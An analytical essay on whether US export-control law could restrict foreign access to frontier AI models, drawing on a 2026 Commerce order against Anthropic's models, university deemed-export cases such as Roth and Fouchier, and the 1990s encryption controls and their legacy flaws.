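The same essay suggests that Fable 5 might be exempt from export controls as widely disseminated software. This argument seems weak because the public had wide access to Fable 5's answers but could not get a copy of the model. The essay also considers sanctions law as an alternative basis for the order. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but sanctions law has an exception for informational materials, and Lutnick would still have had to justify a ban on people from friendly countries.

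Loveless makes the best case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. She argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop a possible leak before settling the technical dispute. Her argument is a good reason for Commerce to have an emergency power over AI models, but a weaker reason to think that Congress had already granted it.

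Many members of Congress seem to have thought the law needed changing. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to Baker McKenzie, it would let Commerce extend existing controls to remote use when that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. When two senators introduced their own version in December 2025, Sen. McCormick's office noted in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists no Senate vote on it. The House vote is awkward for the government because so many members voted to grant a power that Lutnick later assumed he had, though a bill that has passed only one chamber doesn't settle what existing law means.

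No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act. It also invoked the exception for informational materials, which is close to a free-speech argument. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case was about whether an agency can shut off AI services "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

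So the government can still threaten to send another such letter. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't cooperate with the administration's voluntary testing scheme. A company that expects to lose weeks of sales while it fights in court has a strong reason to cooperate even if it thinks it would win.

### Why everyone lost access

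The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans as well. Payment cards and internet addresses may indicate where a customer is, but they don't show citizenship. Even perfect location data would not have identified foreigners inside the United States, whom the order also covered.

Many people also use Claude without having an account with Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists API calls, tools that companies have built for their staff, and software agents that send requests on their own. Suppose an American retailer uses Claude to answer shoppers' questions. Anthropic knows the retailer, and the retailer may know a shopper's delivery address, but neither knows the shopper's nationality. To keep the service running under the order, the retailer would have had to check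 shoppers' documents before letting them ask questions.

With months of warning, Anthropic could probably have built a system to ask direct customers for identity documents. This would have cut off honest foreigners without cutting off Americans. But rival developers could still have bought access through resellers, as in the distillation campaigns. An American reseller would pass a nationality check and could forward the model's answers to them.

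The exemption of 26 June largely avoided this problem. Once the government had approved an organisation, its employees could use Mythos 5 whatever their nationality, so Anthropic had to verify only the organisation and could leave it to control its own staff. A list of approved organisations can work for a model with few, vetted users, but it could not have restored access to Fable 5, which Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

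The shutdown would have been a very poor way to slow rival AI developers. In the earlier illustration, a developer lost about a tenth of a day for each day it used Opus 4.8 instead of the best model. Over the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, that developer would have lost about two days, or less if it switched to another company's model. Researchers who had no intention of building a frontier model also lost access to Fable 5 for all 19 days.

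### Controlling weights and chips instead

Two other US rules would restrict AI without requiring a check on every user.

| | January 2025 rule on weights | June 2026 order | November 2026 rule on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Transfer of the weights of advanced closed models | Any foreign access to two models | Supply of advanced chips to certain data centres |
| Whom the company must identify | Recipients of the weights | Every user | Companies that rent large amounts of computing |
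| Outcome | Never enforced | Withdrawn after 18 days | In force since 19 November |

The first was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with chips. The rule also added controls on closed-weight models, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025). The threshold was 10²⁶ calculations during training. At about 400 trillion useful calculations a second each, 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips would reach it in a little over three months. Models with published weights were exempt, as were closed models less capable than the best published one.

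These exemptions meant that the control on a given model would lapse once an open-weight model overtook it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four months on average, so each new frontier model would have stayed under control for only about that long. The exemptions sensibly avoided restricting models that anyone could already download, but they also limited how much delay the rule could have caused. And because the rule covered only the weights, foreigners could still have used closed models through an API, including for AI research.

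BIS abandoned the rule before its effects could be observed. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule's main requirements were due to take effect, the agency told its officials not to enforce them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Trump administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation. BIS formally removed the control on model weights in November 2026.

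Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model because it adds to what an adversary could already do and restricting it because it has a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. The exemptions in the 2025 rule followed the first approach. The June order followed the second, if Anthropic's tests are right. Hoefer thinks the second approach has more merit than its critics admit, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. It is also easier to run, because officials don't have to keep track of every other model. The two approaches would have led to very different decisions about research help in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about as well as Fable 5 on general ability, so a government that looked only for added risk would have had little reason to restrict Fable 5 alone.

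The November 2026 rule is much more closely related to AI research. BIS says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it wants to stop companies in countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. Those companies could not legally import the best chips but could rent them abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

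Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. One H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. On the assumption above, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ calculations. The threshold is therefore far below what a frontier training run needs, and a Chinese developer could not assemble a large cluster from a few rentals just under it. Data centres that work together as one system also count as one.

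The rule aims to control remote use, but the licence it requires is for the chip itself. BIS didn't have to decide that renting a computer is an export, because shipping a chip to a data centre in Malaysia clearly is one. The Wiley alert concludes that the rule materially narrows the old position on remote access but doesn't entirely overturn it.

The November rule should also be easier to enforce than the June order, because a data centre operator doesn't have to find out the nationality of everyone who uses a model. The operator signs a limited number of large contracts, can ask each business customer who its owners are, and can measure how much computing each one uses. Shell companies may still hide the real owner, and the rule is too new for anyone to know how often they will succeed.

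The rule takes some account of purpose, because it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. A Chinese retailer could claim this exemption and then train a language model on the same chips. The operator would need a way to tell the two uses apart, though it could at least look at how the customer used the chips over several weeks.

### What an order against research help would need

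Lutnick banned all foreign use, including use by hospitals and schools, so he did not have to judge what the models were being used for. An order that withheld only help with AI research would be harder to enforce, because the government would have to know both who was asking and what the answer was for.

An order restricting only a model's help with AI research would first need a legal basis. If answers count as technology only when they help someone develop a controlled item, help with designing advanced AI chips could qualify, because those chips and the related technology are controlled. Help with pretraining a language model would be harder to cover, because BIS has just removed model weights from the control list. BIS could put them back, or use a temporary category that Mayer Brown suggests for technologies not yet on the list. In an essay published shortly before the order and quoted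 in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), Amodei proposed letting the government block a model that poses unacceptable risks, including through automated AI research. That power would block the whole model, not just its help with research.

The government would then have to combine an identity check with a classifier. The earlier illustration had 100 real targets in a million requests. Suppose the order applies only to companies controlled from arms-embargoed countries, that these companies send 5% of the innocent requests, and that half of the real targets hide their ownership. Adding the identity check would reduce the number of wrongly blocked requests from 1,000 to about 50, but it would also reduce the number of targets caught from 95 to about 48.

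The threat of prosecution would probably push providers away from this balance. A company that risks criminal penalties for missing a forbidden request, but not for wrongly blocking a student, has a strong incentive to make its classifier block more. Something similar happened in June, when Anthropic blocked the technique in Amazon's report and caused more false alarms for ordinary programmers. Licences for trusted laboratories could reduce the damage, but officials would have to decide which laboratories should get them. BIS would also have to send the same order to every company with a comparable model, to stop developers from switching.

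A more practical order might follow the November rule and apply only to organisations with enough computing to train a frontier model. Most universities and small companies would fall well below any reasonable threshold. Anthropic can see a customer's questions but can't see how much computing the customer has. The data centre operator can measure that but may know nothing about the questions, so the government would have to require both companies to share information about their customers.

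## Export rules in university research

The June order covered foreign engineers in Anthropic's offices because US export law already treats some conversations on American soil as exports. Universities have worked under this rule for decades, and their experience provides some evidence of how well a government can control knowledge that people share within a laboratory.

### When teaching a student is an export

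Under the Commerce Department's rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Teaching controlled technology to an Iranian-born engineer who later became a Canadian citizen is therefore an export to Canada. According to SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from a national laboratory in California, a release can be a conversation, a look at plans or hands-on training. U.S. permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt.

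The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* gives the justification that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. A student who spends a year beside an experienced engineer also picks up tacit knowledge that a stolen manual would not contain.

Two exclusions keep most university work outside the rule. One of them, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers information that anyone can get and pass on without restriction, for instance from a library, an open conference or a public website. It also covers a manuscript or an algorithm that a researcher sends to foreign co-authors or reviewers, provided the researcher intends it to become public if a journal accepts it.

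The other exclusion, section 734.8 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, covers fundamental research. This means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Results that the researchers intend to publish are free of control even before publication, so a professor can discuss them with a foreign student.

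The definition comes almost word for word from NSDD-189, a directive that President Reagan signed in September 1985. The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, made it policy that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research, agencies were supposed to classify it, and to decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. The directive relied on a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel found that a lot of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to this.

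NSDD-189 also allowed other restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include export control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned academics at the time that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The Commerce exclusion is broader than the directive in one respect, because it also covers research done without federal money, including research by companies.

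### One technique under five contracts

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student without a green card joins a research group in Ohio working on a technique for making advanced chips, and exporting this technique to China requires a licence. The terms of the project mostly determine whether the professor needs a licence to teach the technique to the student.

| Terms of the project | Licence needed to share the technique with the student? |
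|---|---|
| The group develops the technique itself and is free to publish | No, even before publication |
| A company pays, and may check the draft for its own secrets or briefly delay the paper to protect a patent | No |
| A company pays and can veto publication | Yes |
| The company gives up its veto after a year | Yes for the first year, then no |
| The group is free to publish but starts from a company's confidential technique | Yes for the company's technique, no for the group's own results |

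A group can also lose the exclusion by agreeing to limit who may join. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) tells its staff that the exclusion doesn't apply if they have accepted citizenship restrictions on the team.

The student learns the same thing whether or not the company can veto publication. Without the veto, a military laboratory in China can soon read about it too. So the exclusion doesn't depend on how dangerous a technique is. It rests on the assumption that open research seldom produces anything worth policing, and it leaves the government to classify the exceptions. This makes the rule much easier to apply, because a university's compliance officer can read a contract but can't easily predict the military value of an unfinished experiment.

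*A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus*, which discusses the laboratory creation of a relative of smallpox, points out that unpublished research information is subject to US export control. A scientist who withholds a dangerous method may therefore need a licence to discuss it with a colleague abroad, but would not need one to publish it in full. The same would apply to AI developers who withhold a training method because they think it is dangerous, if the government put such methods on its control list.

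### The Roth case

John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, studied plasma, the ionised gas found in lightning and fluorescent lamps. Plasma devices called actuators can control the flow of air over a wing and might replace heavy mechanical flaps. The US Air Force hired Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small company that Roth's former student Daniel Sherman had co-founded, to develop actuators for military drones. Roth consulted on the project.

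The Sixth Circuit described what followed in *United States v. Roth* (2011). Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase was subject to export controls, and the contract barred foreign nationals from the work. He still wanted to use Xin Dai, a Chinese doctoral student, but Sherman objected. They agreed that an American student, Truman Bonds, would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it.

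Golden (2012) reports in *Why the Professor Went to Prison* that this soon proved impractical. The Air Force awarded the second-phase contract in April 2005, and by July the two students were sharing reports with Roth's and Sherman's approval.

In 2006 Roth proposed replacing Dai with an Iranian student. The company refused, and Roth complained to the university. Its export control officer concluded that the data were controlled and warned him not to take any to China, where he was about to lecture. He took a printed project report and more documents on a laptop and a flash drive. In China, he had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account.

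A jury convicted Roth in 2008 on 17 counts, 15 of them for illegal exports, and a judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. The charges came under the Arms Export Control Act, which covers military technology, not the Commerce Department's deemed-export rule. But under both systems, giving controlled technical data to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export.

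Roth argued on appeal that the data weren't military, because he had left the project before anyone put an actuator on a military aircraft and the next tests would have used a commercial aircraft. The judges answered that the controls apply to every stage of a project whose final aim is a military drone. Roth also argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the items were on the official list of controlled military technology. The court held in January 2011 that it was enough for him to know that his conduct was unlawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October.

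Roth told Golden that the government's interpretation of the law was "a deadly threat to free scholarly inquiry". He had a point about how widely the basic science was known, since at least half a dozen countries were studying plasma actuators and Russian researchers had put one on a glider. But that didn't make the Air Force's test results public, and Roth had signed a contract and ignored a direct warning. His case is therefore weak evidence that professors break the rules because they can't tell what is allowed, and better evidence that it is hard to divide one project into open and closed halves. The division lasted about three months, even with only two students working in separate buildings under a clear contract.

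There is also little evidence that Roth's conduct did any damage. The appeals court found that nobody opened the electronic files in China. Physics Today's *Arms export law breaker to get prison sentence* (2009) quotes the trial judge as saying only that the conduct could have harmed US security. According to Golden, the FBI said in 2011 that it didn't know how China had used the information, but that people should assume China planned to use it. That assumption is sensible for an intelligence agency, but it doesn't show how much information leaked.

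### The Fouchier case

The case of Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, concerned one scientific paper, and nobody accused him of hiding anything. He wanted to know whether the bird flu virus H5N1 could evolve to spread through the air between people. His team altered the virus genetically and passed it from one ferret to another, because ferrets catch flu much as humans do. As few as five mutations allowed the virus to spread through the air between ferrets.

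The US government, which had funded the work, asked its biosecurity advisory board about publication. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended removing some details of the method. It reversed that recommendation in March 2012 after seeing a revised manuscript, although a third of its members still opposed publishing. The Dutch government then announced in April that Fouchier needed an export licence to send the manuscript to the American journal *Science*.

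The legal basis for the licence requirement was a 2009 EU regulation that controls listed viruses and the technology for producing them. Enemark (2017) writes in *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations* that no European government had previously required a licence for submitting a manuscript to an international journal. Fouchier could have faced six years in prison or a fine of €78,000 for submitting his without one. He applied under protest and got the licence on 27 April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

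The licence caused little delay, but Erasmus went to court over the principle. The EU regulation exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which it defines as work not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled that neither exemption applied. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that the court found Fouchier had gone beyond known methods, and that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal". The court also ruled that scientists can't decide for themselves whether their research is basic.

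An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in 2015 without deciding whether the research was basic. The court found that Fouchier had nothing to sue over, because he had applied for a licence and received one, and that the lower court should never have heard the case. The government told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that the export control system remained in place. In Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen said the common opinion was that scientists still had to ask for a licence. A researcher who wants a court to decide whether such work is basic research would have to sue before applying, or after a refusal.

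Fouchier would probably have had an easier time under the American exclusion, which depends on whether researchers are free to publish, not on whether they have a practical goal. The difference would matter a great deal for AI because most machine-learning researchers are trying to make something work better, so few of their papers would be basic research under the Haarlem court's reading. If the EU ever listed the technology in the other papers, European researchers would need licences to send them to American journals.

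Refusing a licence might have done little to contain the research. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta, and *Nature* published a similar study by another team in May 2012. Van der Bruggen noted that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, though readers around the world might have it within minutes. The list of viruses also left out H7N9, a new bird flu that had infected 135 people in China and killed 43 of them by September 2013.

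Fouchier argued that publication added no danger because anyone could already find the methods in earlier papers. Enemark replies that collecting scattered information and explaining it clearly takes time and skill, so a paper that does this can help someone even if every piece was already public. He also cites research on weapons programmes which found that success depends on management and organisation, and a published method doesn't supply these.

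Enemark mainly objects that the Dutch government could only allow full publication or forbid it. He proposes a permit for "targeted export", which would let scientists send the complete findings to named recipients who need them. This resembles the vetted access that Anthropic gives some biologists. He admits that targeted export would probably help scientists' careers less than publication. It would also rely on every recipient to keep the findings private.

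### Who follows the rules, and at what cost

Golden reports that the government relies on American universities to disclose their own violations of export rules and usually lets them off with a warning when they do. The University of Tennessee reported the problems with Roth's project to the FBI and other agencies, and prosecutors did not charge the university. As of 2012, Roth was the only professor or university administrator prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act, which had been in force for 36 years. That could mean that professors rarely break the rules or that the government rarely finds out.

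His conviction did get universities' attention. Representatives of more than 75 universities attended government presentations about it, and the University of Arizona made people on export-controlled projects take a course that discusses Roth. Some reactions went further than the law required. A centre for aerodynamics research at the University of Notre Dame, where six of eight projects were export-controlled, turned down applicants from the Middle East, although the law would have let it admit them to the other two. Its director said that getting approval for them, or limiting them to basic research, was "just too difficult".

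Official reviews have also criticized the rules. In 2007 the Commerce Department's Deemed Export Advisory Committee concluded that the deemed-export rule no longer served its purpose effectively and recommended replacing it. Commerce rewrote the rule in 2016 but kept its basic idea. *Beyond Fortress America*, a 2009 report from the National Academies, argued that export controls and visa rules designed for the Cold War were harming American security and the economy. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied nine universities. It found weaknesses in how some of them assessed risks and trained staff, and called for the State and Commerce Departments to give universities better guidance.

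The security case is that foreign governments look for technology in universities. The FBI calls an open campus an ideal place to find recruits and steal research data. The 1985 directive acknowledged that Soviet bloc intelligence was already targeting university research on a small but significant scale, and warned that the problem could grow as universities worked more closely with companies. The Corson panel's reassuring finding may be out of date, because it concerned the Soviet Union, which sent few students to the United States. American universities now train large numbers of engineers from China.

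But those foreign engineers do much of the research. Roth said his foreign applicants were generally much better than his American ones, partly because top American graduates often went straight into industry. If a laboratory turns an applicant away, the applicant can also do the same work in another country, and then the United States loses the student's contribution and still doesn't keep the subject to itself. The argument for controls is therefore strongest where an American laboratory has something that others can't easily reproduce, such as detailed test data for a particular weapon, and weak for general methods that several countries are already developing.

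### How far the rules fit AI

AI researchers publish a great deal, and the export rules don't apply to published work. A professor can teach any student a training method from a public paper, or go through code that anyone can download. Under the current rules, model weights that a developer posts for everyone probably count as published too.

U.S. export rules generally exempt published information, but the Commerce Department still controls some files for making guns after someone posts them online, if the files are ready to load into a machine that produces the gun or its frame. Officials could argue that model weights are similar, because a computer can run them without anyone needing to understand them. But controls on published weights would probably face free-speech objections like those raised against controls on encryption code.

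The fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover results that a company decides to keep proprietary, and the leading companies keep many of their best training methods secret. If the Commerce Department put those methods on its control list, Anthropic would need licences before many of its foreign engineers could work on them. An academic group that was free to publish could keep developing similar methods with students from any country. Anthropic's limit on Fable 5 has the opposite effect, because it restricts academics but not the company's own researchers.

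A private answer from a model is harder to classify, because Claude publishes nothing when it replies to one user. If the reply repeats what is in a published paper, the information was already public and stays outside the rules. If Claude works out a new way to improve a controlled chip design, the exclusion for published information doesn't seem to apply, because Anthropic hasn't made the answer public. The user's plan to publish doesn't help much either, because the fundamental research exclusion covers the results of research and not controlled technology that someone supplies for it. On this reading, Claude's answer would be controlled, like the company's confidential technique in the last row of the table, even though the professor's own results would not be.

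Much of a research assistant's value lies between these two cases. Claude can turn methods from a dozen public papers into working code for one user's computers. Each method is public, so export law may have nothing to control. But Enemark's point about assembling scattered information applies even more to this kind of help than to a journal article, because the model fits the result to the user's problem and can keep correcting it. A rule that separates published from unpublished information would not cover most of this help.

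Intent to publish would also be a poor way to decide who is exempt from an assistance limit, because publication can spread the abilities the limit is meant to contain. Enemark's targeted permits would work better. Anthropic could give full help to researchers who agreed to share sensitive results only with named colleagues, but they would give up open publication, and other scientists would find it harder to check their work.

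Universities know their students' citizenship and can read the contract behind each project, while an AI company usually sees only the request. In Roth's case, the judges could apply the controls to early test data because the Air Force contract showed that the work was for military drones.

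## Export controls on encryption

In the 1990s, the US government tried to stop strong encryption software from leaving the country, but nobody could check everyone who downloaded a file. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments and armed forces had long been its main users, so the State Department classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it.

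The United States restricted encryption exports so that it could keep reading foreign messages. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals quoted a State Department official who said that the spread of encryption products would help foreign intelligence targets keep information from the United States. The government was therefore restricting a tool that protects everyone who uses it because it wanted to spy on some of those users.

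### How PGP got abroad

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Other people posted it online, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had broken export law, which was unclear on whether putting a file on an American server counted as exporting it. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, but even a conviction could not have retrieved the copies already in circulation.

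PGP's supporters also found a gap in the rules, which let anyone mail printed source code abroad. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. For a later version, volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 printed pages and rebuilt the program from them, so nobody had to export an electronic copy.

The later regulations that the Ninth Circuit reviewed still required no licence for printed source code but required one for the same code on a floppy disk. Officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan. The rules also treated posting code online as an export unless the person took precautions to keep foreigners from getting it. Exempting print avoided the political and legal trouble of licensing books, but it reduced the barrier to exporting code to a few weeks of tedious work.

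### Weak versions for export

Most people got encryption through products such as web browsers, not by installing PGP. The US government had more control over these products because large American companies made them. From 1992, it let companies export mass-market software fairly easily if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape, whose browser dominated the early web, offered Americans a 128-bit version and sold a 40-bit version abroad.

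Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible 40-bit keys, and a computer that tests a million a second would get through them all in less than 13 days. The same computer would need about 2,300 years for 56-bit keys, and no realistic number of computers could try every 128-bit key. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used about 120 workstations to break a message from Netscape's export version in eight days. An intelligence agency could presumably do it much faster.

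At the end of 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which then relaxed the limits in steps:

| From | What companies could export without a separate licence for each sale |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys |
| January 1997 | 56-bit products, if the company promised to build in key recovery |
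| End of 1998 | 56-bit products after one government review, without that promise |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length after one review; public source code after notifying the government |

Sales to a few embargoed countries remained illegal throughout. Few customers wanted key recovery, which meant giving a third party a spare key so that officials with legal authority could read the messages. By the time the government dropped key recovery as a condition of export, 56-bit keys were no longer safe. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000.

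Programmers outside the United States released strong encryption software before these changes. In 1995 Eric Young, an Australian, began publishing free, full-strength software for the same security protocol that Netscape's browser used. Another Australian program, Fortify, converted the export version of the browser to 128-bit keys.

### Whether code is speech

Daniel Bernstein challenged the controls in 1995, while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had noticed that the rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short string from which nobody can work out the original. To show that this distinction made no sense, he wrote Snuffle, a program of fewer than four printed pages that turns a hash function into an encryption system. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in English and an academic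 paper about the method. It exempted the paper only after he sued.

A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein on 6 May 1999. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that it was regulating what the code does, not what it expresses, but the majority held that speech doesn't lose its protection just because it also has a function.

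They then found that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and they had no more specific criteria to follow. They had to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but the president had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

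This ruling did not become a lasting precedent. According to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge. She had ruled for Bernstein three times, but in 2003 she found that he lacked standing to challenge the new rules.

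The other main case has more legal force. Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* adds that he worried about whether he could still accept foreign students into the class. Officials told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but might need a licence to export it electronically. The trial judge ruled against him, holding that source code was not expressive enough for constitutional protection.

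The Sixth Circuit reversed the trial court's decision in *Junger v. Daley* on 4 April 2000. It held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said the government may regulate what code does if it shows that the harm is real, that the rule will reduce it, and that the rule burdens speech no more than necessary. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules met this test. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether Junger could challenge the rules as amended that January.

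*Junger* therefore gives people who publish source code good protection in the four states the Sixth Circuit covers, and *Bernstein* gives those in other states a persuasive argument. Neither case settles what the government may do to a company that sells access to an AI model.

Anthropic's own limit on Fable 5 raises no First Amendment question, because the amendment restricts only the government, but a government order would raise one. The *Bernstein* panel's complaints about open-ended discretion would fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter well, since the letter gave no reason for the restriction and no criteria for a licence. But Anthropic would first have to show that the order restricted expression. Claude's answers look like expression, since they consist of English and source code, and the panel thought Bernstein's English instructions were even closer to the core of free speech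 than his code. However, no judge in either case had to decide whether anyone is speaking when a program composes the text. *Bernstein* would give a foreign customer little help, because the panel relied on the author's right to speak rather than foreigners' right to hear him.

Model weights are harder to defend as speech because almost nobody reads them. The closest comparison is object code, which is also meant for computers, and the *Bernstein* panel expressly left its status open. When an agent such as Claude repairs a failed training job on a customer's computers, it does work for the customer as well as supplying text, so a court could treat a restriction on that work as a rule about a service. If judges thought some speech was involved, the *Junger* test would still apply. The government would then have to show that its rule actually reduced the harm, which is difficult when foreigners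 can get the same help elsewhere.

### The foreign-availability argument

Under export law, a seller can often argue that a licence requirement is pointless because foreign companies offer an equivalent product. The 1996 rules denied sellers of encryption software this argument, along with the exclusions for published information and fundamental research.

Critics of the controls tried to show how many foreign substitutes there were. In June 1999, a survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 used strong algorithms that American companies could not freely export. One co-author worked for Network Associates, which owned PGP and would profit from looser rules, but the products were on public sale, so anyone could check the list.

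The survey is strong evidence that a foreign government or a careful criminal could get good encryption without buying it from an American company, but it doesn't show how many people did. A government that collects huge numbers of messages gains a lot if most people keep their software's default encryption, even if experts can protect themselves. PGP was hard to use. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave 12 people 90 minutes to send a signed and encrypted email with PGP, and only a third of them succeeded. Netscape's browser encrypted purchases automatically, so its weak export version mattered far more to the average user than the existence of PGP.

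On this view, the controls worked for most of the 1990s because they delayed strong encryption in mass-market products by up to eight years. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, partly accepted this in its 1996 study *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. It recommended making 56-bit products easy to export immediately and relaxing the controls gradually, but not abolishing them. It also found that the controls had weakened Americans' security, since a company that didn't want to maintain two versions of a product might sell the weak one everywhere.

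The export controls probably delayed the spread of encryption by less than eight years, because slow computers, a patent on a leading encryption method that lasted until 2000, and low customer demand also held it back. Ten years after the government relaxed the rules, most websites still sent ordinary pages unencrypted, though no export rule required them to. But the controls clearly kept foreign users of American browsers on 40-bit keys for several years, and those users had little reason to notice.

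This success is a poor guide to what a limit on AI research help could achieve. The encryption controls worked best against people who made no effort to improve their security. Anthropic's limit is aimed at developers with money, engineers and a strong reason to look for a substitute. They are more like the people who scanned 6,000 pages than the average Netscape user, and they can also turn to open-weight models. Students who depend on whatever Claude provides are more like the average user, so the limit may slow them more than the developers it targets.

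### Flaws that outlasted the controls

Websites had to communicate with the export versions of browsers, so programmers built the weak encryption methods into server software. Many servers still accepted these methods in 2015, fifteen years after American companies stopped needing them.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack on the 512-bit keys that the old rules had allowed for setting up a connection. These keys rely on the difficulty of factoring a large number, so they have to be much longer than the 40-bit keys that scramble the messages. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's wireless router, intercepts the browser's first message and changes it to request export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should refuse the key because it didn't request one, but a bug made many browsers accept it. The attacker can then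 factor the key and read the traffic. Factoring a key took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing, and because servers often reused keys, one factored key could expose many connections. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable at the time of the announcement.

Logjam, which followed in May, used a similar trick against Diffie-Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a key. It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, not a browser bug. Diffie-Hellman relies on a large prime number, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

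There is no good evidence that criminals exploited either flaw widely, and the companies that left obsolete code in their products share the blame. Still, the weak encryption that the government wanted for foreigners in the 1990s left Americans, among others, exposed in 2015. Fallback to an older Claude model carries less of this risk because Anthropic can remove the classifier from its own servers at any time, whereas the export methods were in software on millions of computers that nobody could update all at once.

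### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

The newest restrictions on cryptography concern attacks, though Anthropic has openly published some of its own work on them. Its post *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use.

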